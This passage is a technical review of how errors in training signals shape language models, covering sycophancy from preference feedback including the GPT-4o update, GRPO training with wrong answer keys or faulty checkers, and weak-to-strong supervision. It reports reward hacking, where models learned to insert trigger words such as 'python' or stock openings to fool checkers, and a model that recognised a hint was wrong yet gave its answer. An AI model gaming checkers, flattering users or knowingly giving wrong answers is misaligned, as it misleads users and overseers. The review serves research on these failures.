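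This trend can't show that larger models learn rater errors more thoroughly, though people sometimes cite it as evidence of that. The PaLM base models had no preference training, and the instruction tuning didn't use preference labels. Wei and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at working out which option matches the user's opinion. Fine-tuning on examples in which a claim's truth was unrelated to the user's view reduced how often the models repeated the user's view by between 4.7% and 10.0%, depending on the model.

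*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) separates two behaviours that early studies tended to combine. The study tested 13 versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from base models to finished assistants. Every base model already shifted its answer towards a claim in the prompt, and shifted further when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," base models largely kept their answers, but every post-trained version abandoned correct answers more often than its base model did.

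Some of the post-trained versions had supervised fine-tuning but no preference training, so preference labels can't be the only cause of this behaviour. The labels may still contribute indirectly, because many fine-tuning examples come from models that have had preference training.

Size is a poor predictor of sycophancy in newer models. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found that larger models kept their correct answers more reliably when users disagreed, the reverse of the old trend. *SyPS* (2026), which measures sensitivity to social cues in prompts, found that its largest model, with 70 billion parameters, was the least sensitive, but that sensitivity varied widely among models with 7 to 14 billion.

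A recent result points in the other direction. *Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (2026) gave models wrong hints on hard arithmetic problems, and the stronger models followed them more often. GPT-3.5, an old and much weaker model, never followed the hints on the hard problems but did so on 24 to 32% of easier ones. The paper argues that justifying a wrong answer takes ability. It examines only eight failures closely. In these, the strong model worked out the correct answer, noted that the hint was wrong, and gave the hint's answer anyway.

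Successive releases don't follow a steady trend either. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), the average sycophancy score of Google's Gemini models rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in generation 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in generation 3.0. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 1.77 and Opus 5.5 scored 1.60 in Anthropic's own audits, on a scale from 1 to 10. Releases differ in much more than size, so these figures mainly suggest that developers' training choices can outweigh any effect of scale.

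### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case of sycophancy from biased feedback is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

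OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward subtracts 0.5 points from flattering answers, while user feedback adds 1 point multiplied by a weight. At a weight of 0.25, the net effect is a penalty of 0.25 points, and training with β = 0.25 cuts flattery from 10% to 4%. At a weight of 0.75, the net effect is a bonus of 0.25 points, and flattery rises from 10% to 23%.

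OpenAI says it believes its explanation but published no experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so it is uncertain how much the user ratings contributed. The company also says that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations can sometimes make sycophancy worse. Similarly, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points with no further training.

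OpenAI's pre-launch tests missed the problem partly because they relied on similar feedback. In trials with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model, but a preference for agreeable answers would have raised its ratings in those trials as it had raised the reward in training. The launch process included no test for sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company launched it because of the positive signals from users.

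## Reinforcement learning with wrong answer keys and faulty checkers

A program that compares a model's answer with an answer key gives no credit for flattery, so reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) avoids the kind of bias that spoiled the GPT-4o update. But the key or the program can be wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, finds that programs that match answers to a key mostly err by rejecting correct answers. In one audit it cites, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct. Test suites for code and language-model judges mostly err by accepting wrong answers.

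### How GRPO uses the verdicts

Most of the experiments on this problem use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm from DeepSeek. Each training step works like this:

1. The model writes a group of answers to one question, often 8 or 16.
2. The checker gives each answer a reward, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
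4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

If two of eight answers pass, each passing answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failing answer gets −0.58. If only one passes, it gets 2.65, so rare passes have the largest effect. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question on that step.

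### Youden's index and the direction of learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what happens to GRPO when the checker makes random errors. The answer depends on Youden's index, J, which is the rate at which the checker accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. A perfect checker has a J of 1 and a coin flip has a J of 0. Let p be the probability that the model answers a question wrongly. In the simplest version of the theory, with one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer, p changes at the rate

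dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · [p(1 − p)]²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the recorded rewards. Only J can be negative, so its sign decides the direction. Wrong answers die out when J is positive, keep their share when J is zero, and take over when J is negative. Rad and colleagues conclude that noise with a positive J changes the speed of learning and not its destination.

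They estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps. That is right while the model gets about half its answers wrong, but the slowdown grows as the model improves. The table shows solutions to their equation for a checker that rejects 25% of correct answers and accepts 25% of wrong ones (J = 0.5), and a model that starts out getting half its answers wrong.

| Target share of wrong answers | Steps needed, relative to a perfect checker |
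|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 times |
| 1% | 4.9 times |
| 0.1% | 14 times |

With a perfect checker, nearly every answer passes late in training, so σ becomes small and dividing by it magnifies the few differences that remain. False rejections keep σ large. The share of wrong answers late in training then falls as 1/t, where t is the number of steps, instead of 1/t². Random checker errors therefore flatten the slope as well as multiplying the training required.

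Random errors leave the final result of training unchanged only under two further conditions. The model must sometimes produce a correct answer, because GRPO cannot reinforce an answer that never appears, and training must have no KL penalty. With a KL penalty, the model settles where the effect of the reward balances the pull back towards the starting model, and a lower J weakens the effect of the reward. Suppose a developer sets the penalty so that a perfect checker would reduce wrong answers from 50% to 7%. By the same equations, the checker with 25% errors leaves them at about 18% however long training lasts, so purely random errors can cap performance. This may partly explain a result that Gupta and Joshi describe, in which random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points depending on the model, since that study used a KL penalty. However, the study also used a fixed amount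 of training and omitted GRPO's usual limit on update size, so the penalty may not be the main cause.

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems with no KL penalty. They ran each program the model wrote against the problem's tests and flipped some verdicts at random, with a new draw for every answer. The starting model solved 12.8% of the 594 validation problems. The table shows the results after two passes over the training problems.

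| J | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The effect of training clearly changes direction at J = 0, and a J only slightly below zero nearly wiped out the model's ability to solve these problems. Part of that collapse may come from answers that ran past the length limit, which the training software scored as failures. The runs were too short to show whether the noisy ones would have caught up with the clean one, so that remains a prediction.

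The two runs with a J of 0.3 show that the kind of error also matters, at least early on, and the equation accounts for this. When a model gets 87% of its answers wrong, a checker that accepts 70% of wrong answers produces a wide spread of rewards, while one whose only error is rejecting correct answers produces a narrow spread. Dividing by the narrower spread makes learning more than twice as fast. The advantage should reverse once most answers are correct.

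### The dispute over wrong and random rewards

In the theory, a model learns nothing from rewards with a J of zero. Yet Shao and colleagues (2025) reported that random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Training on answer keys made up of the model's own wrong answers raised the score by up to 24 points. Lv and colleagues (2025) flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, and a general-purpose Qwen model of the same size still climbed from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without flips. These results suggested that label quality hardly mattered.

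According to Gupta and Joshi, the gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer mathematics competition, and models from the Llama and OLMo families improved little or got worse. One explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the MATH-500 test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Another is that clipping, GRPO's limit on the size of updates, amplifies habits the model already has, such as reasoning in the style of code. Researchers have not settled which is right. Under either explanation, the gain comes from what the model learned in pretraining, so it is weak evidence of how much label errors matter in general.

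Zhu and Kang challenged the result for wrong keys. They removed the 16.4% of Shao and colleagues' "wrong" answers that were actually correct and trained the same Qwen model on the rest. It scored lower than a model trained on clean keys, by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME problems and 8.5 on problems from AMC, an easier competition. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting an answer in a box, so most of its gain may have come from learning the right format. When each model had several attempts at a problem, the one trained on wrong keys solved fewer problems than the untrained model.

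They also tried random integers as keys, and the model's score fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting level. Random keys are worse than random rewards in the theory as well. A random integer is almost never the right answer, so the few model answers that match it are nearly all wrong, which puts J slightly below zero.

The loss averaged 1.5 points with 10% of the keys wrong and rose steadily as that share grew. With half the keys wrong, Zhu and Kang tried five GRPO variants that other researchers had designed to make training more stable or less biased. All five ended between 3.1 and 7.3 points below plain GRPO on clean keys, and none beat plain GRPO on the same noisy keys by more than 2 points on every test.

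Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) reached a much milder conclusion in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 basic Python problems and, with a fixed probability, inverted all the test results for a question. The average reward on validation problems stayed within 1 point of the clean run at noise rates up to 20% and within about 2 points at 30%, then dropped substantially at 40%. There were only 90 validation problems, and the 95% interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the true losses could be larger.

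Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, replaced correct keys with the model's own most common wrong answer, which should be especially misleading. Qwen models trained on mathematics or science still improved with up to 70% of the keys wrong, the highest tolerance among these studies. Llama models on the same subjects, and a Qwen model on graph puzzles, did noticeably worse once half the keys were wrong.

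Some of the disagreement comes from using different baselines. Rahman and colleagues emphasise that their Qwen models kept improving on the starting model, whereas Zhu and Kang measure how far a model falls short of clean training. A model can do both, as Lv and colleagues found when theirs gained 67 points over its starting score but ended about 4 points below clean training.

### Redrawn noise and fixed wrong keys

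The bigger difference may be that Plesner and colleagues redrew their errors each time a question came up, so a question with inverted results on one pass would probably have correct results on the next. Inverting a whole group of pass-or-fail rewards reverses the sign of every advantage, so at a noise rate of e, the average advantage is 1 − 2e times the clean one. At 20% noise, every question still pushes the model in the right direction on average, at 60% of full strength.

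If the key wrongly lists 12 when the right answer is 15, the checker accepts correct answers at a rate of zero. J for that question is then minus the share of wrong answers that are 12, which is zero if the model never answers 12 and negative if it sometimes does.

Suppose half the questions in a training set have wrong answer keys, and a quarter of the model's wrong answers to those questions match the key.

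| Questions | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right key | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Wrong key | 0% | 25% | −0.25 |
| Average of the two | 50% | 12.5% | 0.375 |

If a checker had the same average error rates but drew its errors afresh for every answer, J would be 0.375 on every question. Given enough steps and no KL penalty, the model would learn the right answer to every question. With fixed keys, the average J is the same, but the model learns the right answer to half the questions, and training pushes it away from the right answer on the other half. If learning one question had no effect on any other, accuracy would level off at 50%, and more passes over the data would not raise it.

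Learning one question usually does affect others. A model that gets better at algebra on well-keyed questions will also get better at the algebra in badly keyed ones. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, give a condition for this to win out early in training. The share of wrong keys must be below

γG_c / (γG_c + G_n)

Here G_c and G_n are the average strengths of the updates from well-keyed and badly keyed questions. The factor γ measures how much an update towards the right answer on a well-keyed question also favours the right answer on a badly keyed one. If both kinds of update are equally strong, the limit is 50% when γ is 1, 33% when γ is 0.5, and 20% when γ is 0.25. With half the keys wrong, learning from well-keyed questions carries over to badly keyed ones only if γG_c is larger than G_n. The proof also assumes that, on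 badly keyed questions, the model starts out more likely to give the right answer than the wrong one in the key.

If the model's answers never match the wrong keys, G_n is zero and the limit disappears. Those questions are wasted, but they don't train the model to give wrong answers. Yang and colleagues compared the two cases by training Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems. They replaced some keys with strings the model would almost never write, and others with wrong answers it had just produced. Before this training, the model averaged 24.8% on six mathematics tests.

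| Wrong keys | Score, keys the model never matches | Score, keys it sometimes matches |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 37.0% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 35.0% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% |

The model still improved a lot with either kind of key when fewer than 90% of the keys were wrong. At 90%, the matching keys pushed it below its starting point. At 50% and 70%, the gap between the columns is smaller than the theory might suggest. The steep drop from 10% to 30% in the first column is also hard to explain by wasted questions alone. More than half of that drop comes from the 2024 and 2025 AIME tests, which are small. The matching keys also changed with the model's answers during training, so the experiment does not quite test fixed keys.

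The difference between redrawn and fixed errors therefore explains why Plesner and colleagues' 20% noise could be nearly harmless while even 10% wrong keys did some harm to Zhu and Kang's model. It can't explain why Rahman and colleagues' Qwen models improved with 70% of the keys fixed to a common wrong answer. That improvement requires learning to carry over strongly from the remaining 30%.

This may depend on how the model solves problems. Rahman and colleagues found that their Llama model earned training rewards almost as quickly from wrong keys as from right ones, which suggests that it was memorising answers. Its written reasoning often did not support its answers, even the correct ones. They then further trained the base version of the 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and fine-tuned it on worked solutions with explicit reasoning. This version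 improved during reinforcement learning with 70% of the keys wrong, while the standard instruction-tuned version did not. Fine-tuning on final solutions without the reasoning helped much less. A model that reasons its way to an answer should have a higher γ than one that memorises each answer separately, although the study did not measure γ.

As in fine-tuning, wrong answer keys should do more harm when their errors follow a pattern. If the person who wrote the keys always forgot to count one endpoint of an interval, the model can learn to make the same mistake on new questions.

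A direct test would train one model on the same questions at the same error rate, with errors redrawn in one run and fixed in the other. Neither Plesner and colleagues nor Zhu and Kang made this comparison. Redrawn errors can also hurt training. At a noise rate of 10%, Plesner and colleagues found that flipping the verdicts on individual answers lowered Qwen3 8B's best validation reward by 3.6 points, compared with 0.9 points for inverting whole groups, though they ran the individual flips only twice. When all eight answers to a question are correct, inverting the whole group still gives eight equal rewards and no update. Independent flips hit at least one of the eight 57% of the time, and the update pushes the model away from a correct answer. These pushes cancel out on average, but they make training less steady.

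### Checkers that accept wrong answers

A weak test suite also makes the same mistake every time, but it usually accepts correct programs. It therefore can't make J negative on any question. If it accepts every correct program and 60% of the wrong ones, J is 0.4.

J is an incomplete guide here because it treats all wrong answers alike. Weak tests always accept some wrong programs and always reject others, and GRPO rewards the accepted ones exactly as it rewards correct ones. In Rad and colleagues' analysis, when several answers earn the same reward, the one most common at the start eventually replaces the rest. If that answer is a wrong program, the model ends up giving it every time.

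Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, checked whether this happens with real tests, fixing the main hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 250 basic Python tasks, using either the original tests (about three per task) or generated tests (about 105 per task). Each version had five runs of 400 steps, with everything else the same. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but the model trained with them was only 0.20 points behind on new tasks. Zhang puts the largest plausible gap at 0.75 points.

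The false passes did not become more common during training, even in 800-step runs with two other small models. Untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program, so training was rewarding mistakes the models already made. About half of the apparent false passes came from faults in the larger test set or time limits rather than from mistakes by the model.

This reassuring result covers only small models and short runs. Training improved scores on new tasks by only about 2 to 3 points on one test set and less than 2 on the other, so a loss of 0.75 points could be around a third of the benefit. Zhang could also predict fairly well which tasks would give false passes by sampling just 16 programs per task from the model before training. Repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of the false passes.

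False passes do far more damage when they depend on something the model can easily add to any answer. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Egashira and colleagues (2026) on arithmetic tasks with deliberately faulty checkers. A checker that passed any answer containing the word "python" cut accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. Another that passed answers starting with "Certainly" left accuracy stuck at 64.3%. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to use it.

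Measuring J before training would miss this danger. If 1% of the model's wrong answers contain the trigger word and the checker is otherwise perfect, J starts at 0.99. As training spreads the word to every answer, J falls to zero because the checker accepts everything. The same thing has happened with language models as judges. In one study in the review, the judge tended to pass answers with stock openings, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:".

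A similar loop can start without an outside checker. Some methods use the model's own most common answer as the key, which lets developers train on questions nobody has labelled. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) followed one such run with Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The model came to answer "1" to almost every question. Its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, while its training reward rose from 1.35 to 2.00 because its answers now agreed with the majority.

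### Correcting the rewards or the keys

When a checker's error rates are known, a developer can undo random errors on average, much as with noisy preference labels:

corrected reward = (recorded reward − rate of accepting wrong answers) / J

Wrong answers then receive an average reward of 0 and correct ones an average of 1, but the variance is higher when J is small. The correction has to come after GRPO's normalisation step, because subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation would cancel any shift or rescaling of the raw rewards.

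Cai and colleagues (2025) developed a second version that needs only the rate at which the checker rejects correct answers. A developer can estimate this rate during training by having a small language model recheck about a tenth of the rejected answers. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, this method raised a model's score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the checker rejected correct answers because of their format. With the errors of real checkers, the two versions raised scores by only 1.2 to 2.8 points over training with the uncorrected reward.

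This second version was one of the five methods that failed in Zhu and Kang's experiments, even though they gave it the true share of wrong keys. The method assumes the same error rate on every question. But if half the keys are wrong, the rewards are correct on half the questions and favor wrong answers on the rest. An average correction changes the size of the updates but not their direction.

Replacing the wrong keys works better when the model can find the right answers. Yang and colleagues track the model's most common answer to each question during training. If that answer has stayed the same and its share has been rising, they replace the key with it. With half the keys wrong, this raised the average score from 36.1% to 44.9% when the wrong keys were answers the model never gave, and from 35.5% to 41.9% when they were answers it sometimes gave. The 44.9% is close to the 44.5% the model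 reached without replacement when only 10% of the keys were wrong.

The method is a cautious version of the majority voting that collapsed in *Don't Peek at the Answer*. It replaces a key only after the model has improved and only where the model's answers are stable. It still can't correct a mistake that the model makes consistently. When 90% of the keys were wrong answers the model had produced, replacement brought the score back only to 25.1%, about where the model started.

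A second checker can supply information the model doesn't have. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's review, developers sent answers that the rule-based checker had rejected to a small language model. This raised scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points and added 6% to the time per step. In another, a model trained on its own majority answers. Adding correct labels for 20% of problems prevented a collapse if the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not if they chose them at random.

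### More training, more data and larger models

More training can make fixed wrong keys more harmful. In Zhu and Kang's experiments, the model trained only on wrong keys peaked after about 200 steps and then declined, while the model trained on clean keys improved until about step 600. With half the keys wrong, scores on AIME problems showed signs of collapse after 400 steps. On the S-shaped curve that Khatri and colleagues fitted, redrawn errors should mostly raise the compute needed, while fixed errors should lower the ceiling or bend the curve downwards. Nobody in this dispute has fitted the curve at several noise levels.

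More questions helped even when the share of wrong keys stayed the same. Yang and colleagues kept half the keys wrong and repeated their experiment with 4,000 problems instead of 800. The average score rose from 36.1% to 40.5% when the model's answers never matched the wrong keys, and from 35.5% to 37.8% when they sometimes did. Wrong keys did not cap the gains from new data over this range, but the gain was smaller when the model could learn the wrong answers. There was no matching clean run at 4,000 problems, so it isn't clear how much of the possible gain was lost.

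The evidence on model size is weaker. Zhu and Kang trained five models on 600 questions from BIRD, the text-to-SQL dataset, once with the original errors and once with the errors corrected. The models were Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1, which is the largest at 685 billion parameters. On a corrected test set, all five models, including the largest, scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained with the errors. Adding Cai and colleagues' correction did not reliably help, and left the models 5.1 to 16.3 points behind clean training.

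These figures can't show whether model size increases or reduces the damage. The models come from four developers, with different pretraining data and different prior training in SQL. They are also hard to rank by size, because GPT-OSS-120B uses only about 5 billion of its parameters for each token and Qwen3-235B about 22 billion, while the two smallest models use all of theirs. The training set was also small, and each model went over it ten times, so every wrong query could do harm ten times.

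Greater model size could either help or hurt when answer keys are wrong or checkers are faulty. A more capable model is more likely to start out favouring the right answer over the one in a wrong key, which is one of the conditions for learning to carry over. But it may also be better at memorising wrong keys and finding answers that fool the checker. Gupta and Joshi note that a model too weak to produce a trigger can't exploit it. A controlled test would train several sizes of model from one family on the same questions, with clean and wrong keys. Existing studies are a poor substitute because 44 of the 46 in the review that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and few went above 32 billion parameters.

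## Large models trained by weaker supervisors

The most direct way to test whether larger models copy their supervisor's mistakes is to train models of several sizes on labels from a small language model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using tasks with reference labels so they could see what each trained model did where its supervisor was wrong. They wanted to learn how people might one day supervise models more capable than themselves.

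### The design and the main results

For each task, Burns and colleagues trained three models:

1. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model on correct labels and had it label a fresh set of examples. This is the supervisor.
2. They fine-tuned a larger pretrained model, the student, on the supervisor's labels, mistakes included.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to find the ceiling.

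They scored the student by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling model 85%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 10/25, or 0.4. PGR can fall while accuracy rises. With the same supervisor, a bigger student that scores 72% has a PGR of 0.34 if its ceiling is 95%.

The models came from the GPT-4 family and covered a ten-million-fold range of pretraining compute, so "larger" here means more pretraining as well as more parameters.

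| Task | Gap recovered | Effect of a larger student on PGR |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language classification tasks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rose |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% when the two models were close in size | Fell |
| Preference pairs used to train ChatGPT | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Little change |

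The large models nearly always outperformed their weaker supervisors, but their margin was smallest on preference pairs, the task closest to real post-training. Scoring for that task counted people's choices as correct, so a model would lose points for avoiding the raters' biases as well as for real mistakes.

Simple changes to training helped on some tasks. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues added a loss term that rewards the student for being confident in its own prediction, even when the label contradicts it. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. The added term slightly hurt smaller students, whose own predictions are less reliable. On preference pairs, first training the student to predict the text of all the answers, ignoring which answer had won, raised PGR by 10 to 20 points.

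### Copying and model size

Without the extra loss term, students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have repeated some of the supervisors' mistakes, though larger students repeated fewer. A hypothetical example shows how much this matters when the supervisor is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions.

| Student | Agrees when supervisor is right | Agrees when supervisor is wrong | Overall agreement | Accuracy |
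|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 95% | 60% | 84.5% | 78.5% |
| Larger | 95% | 40% | 78.5% | 84.5% |

The larger student in the table matches the truth better than it matches its training labels. Burns and colleagues saw this in a few cases, all with the confidence term.

The trend is weaker evidence than it looks, because a student's own mistake on a yes-or-no question also matches the supervisor's label when that label is wrong. Larger models make fewer mistakes of their own, so they would agree less with the supervisor's errors even if they were just as likely to learn its wrong labels. Still, the larger students didn't repeat more of the errors, even though they had more capacity to learn them.

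When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on preference pairs often rose early in training and then fell, well before the end of a single pass over the data. Stopping at the best point would have raised PGR by about 5 points on preference pairs and 15 on the language tasks, but identifying that point requires correct labels. Burns and colleagues expect that with unlimited data from the same supervisor, a student trained in the ordinary way would imitate it perfectly, giving a PGR of zero. Adding labels can therefore increase copying, even though using a larger student can reduce it.

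### Predictable and random errors

Burns and colleagues tested which errors students copy by varying the kind of error while keeping the share of wrong labels the same. They ran science questions from a dataset called SciQ through a mid-sized model and used its internal activations as a list of features. Supervisors and students were both linear classifiers, but the supervisors used only the first part of the list and the students used more of it. A student could therefore reproduce all of its supervisor's answers by ignoring the extra features.

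Students trained on these perfectly predictable labels did little better than their supervisors. Burns and colleagues then took a set of correct labels and flipped some at random until the set was only as accurate as the supervisors' labels. Students trained on this set scored far above that accuracy.

A third version added random flips to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features. The students roughly matched that supervisor's original accuracy, so training had averaged out the random flips but kept the predictable errors. This result separates the two kinds of error most clearly, though it involves only linear classifiers and one dataset.

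Experiments with full language models gave similar results. At a fixed error rate, students' performance varied widely depending on which labels were wrong. When the wrong labels were all on the longest prompts, students learned the errors much faster than they learned those of an ordinary supervisor. Accuracy often kept improving throughout training when the wrong labels were random.

In the most extreme test, each prompt included the supervisor's label, worded as the user's opinion. The student could match every label by repeating that opinion, much as a sycophantic model does. PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence term.

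### When a student can't fit the mistakes

A student model corrects a weaker supervisor's mistake when the student can't fit the wrong label without contradicting correct labels on similar examples, according to *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024). Averaging alone doesn't explain these corrections, because a small supervisor's errors aren't random.

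In a hypothetical example, a supervisor wrongly labels 20 of 100 positive film reviews as negative. The reviews consist of 20 groups of five paraphrases, and the student always gives the same answer to every paraphrase in a group.

- If there is one mistake in each group, matching it would mean contradicting four correct labels. The student fits the labels best by calling every review positive, so it disagrees with the supervisor 20 times and makes no errors.
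- If the mistakes fill four whole groups, the student can match all 100 labels, and it copies all 20 mistakes.

Lang and colleagues call the property that separates these cases expansion. It holds with strength c if the neighbours (such as paraphrases) of any sizeable share of the correctly labelled examples include at least c times that share of the mislabelled examples. So any half of the correctly labelled examples must have at least a fraction c/2 of the mislabelled ones as neighbours. In the example, c is about 1 when the mistakes are spread out and 0 when they fill whole groups.

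For a student that treats neighbours alike, and under some further conditions, they prove that

student's true error ≤ student's disagreement with the labels + α(1 − 1.5c)

where α is the supervisor's error rate within one true class. With the mistakes spread out, the bound is 20% − 10% = 10%. The student's real error is zero, so the bound is loose, but it does guarantee an improvement on the supervisor's 20%. With the mistakes in whole groups, the bound is 0% + 20% = 20%, which is exactly right.

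Lang and colleagues tested the theory on film reviews. Their supervisor was a crude rule that labeled a review positive if it used "incredible" more often than "horrible", and negative if it used "horrible" more often. The student was a linear classifier that took a pretrained model's representation of the text as input. The errors below are the worst of five runs, and the bound comes from a tighter version of the formula.

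| True class | Estimated c | Supervisor's error | Bound on student's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 37% | 35% |

The student corrected the supervisor's errors only on the class where the theory guaranteed correction. The result is from a single dataset, and the estimates of c came from a rough search for the worst case.

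The theory doesn't settle whether larger students copy more or fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. A model with a better grasp of meaning should treat paraphrases alike, which helps it correct mistakes, but a model with more capacity can also learn the mistakes as exceptions. On this account, biases such as a preference for long answers look hard to correct. Raters who overrate a padded answer will probably overrate its paraphrases, which are also padded, so the mistakes affect whole groups of paraphrases.

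*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) describes a different advantage of capable students. In one of its theoretical models, the student learns the easy features of a task from its supervisor and gets the hard ones, which the supervisor can't represent, from its own pretraining. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which a larger student converges on the supervisor's average prediction. That average is often better than any single prediction, but it still contains any mistake that all the predictions share.

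### Models that predict people well

Burns and colleagues raise the main objection to their own results. Their students had not been trained to predict small models' outputs, so the small models' mistakes may have been unusually hard to fit. But language models learn from human text, so very capable ones will probably be very good at predicting what people think. If a model can predict a rater's mistakes, it can learn the rater's judgments as easily as the truth, and the trend with size could reverse. Some rater errors, such as a preference for longer answers, are already easy to predict.

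They also worry that the students' pretraining data contained questions much like the test questions, along with people's answers. That would make the right answers easier to bring out than knowledge no person had written down. An experiment with images avoids this problem. AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, labelled pictures for a newer model pretrained without labels. The student reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%, for a PGR of 0.42.

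### Newer tests

Researchers have since repeated the basic result with openly available models. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) used the confidence term and paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, on 15 of the original language tasks. On average, the supervisors scored 79.2%, the students 82.5% and the ceiling models 86.3%, which gives a PGR of 0.46.

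Students gained more on tasks where their mistakes differed most from the supervisor's before training. The correlation between the similarity of their mistakes and the gain was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy between the two models. Consistent with this, the theoretical model in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) shows a student picking up less of a misleading feature from its supervisor when the two encode that feature differently.

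Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. If a strong model labels the training data for another strong model, the student may therefore have little independent basis for rejecting a wrong label.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, varied the amount of pretraining instead of model size. They trained 154 snapshots of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, taken at different points in pretraining, on preference labels from a 1-billion-parameter supervisor. With more pretraining, the snapshots' accuracy rose from below the supervisor's to above it, then levelled off.

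Yao and colleagues attribute the plateau to noise in the supervisor's labels, which would mean that label noise caps the gains from pretraining. Their theory allows for such a cap because its limit on the student's final error includes a term that grows with the supervisor's bias. But accuracy might level off at the same point even with correct labels.

In Anthropic's *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to supervise a 4-billion-parameter one on chat preferences. Two of the researchers spent a week tuning earlier methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine AI agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, then worked on the problem for five days and reached 0.97. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method also reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47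 on code.

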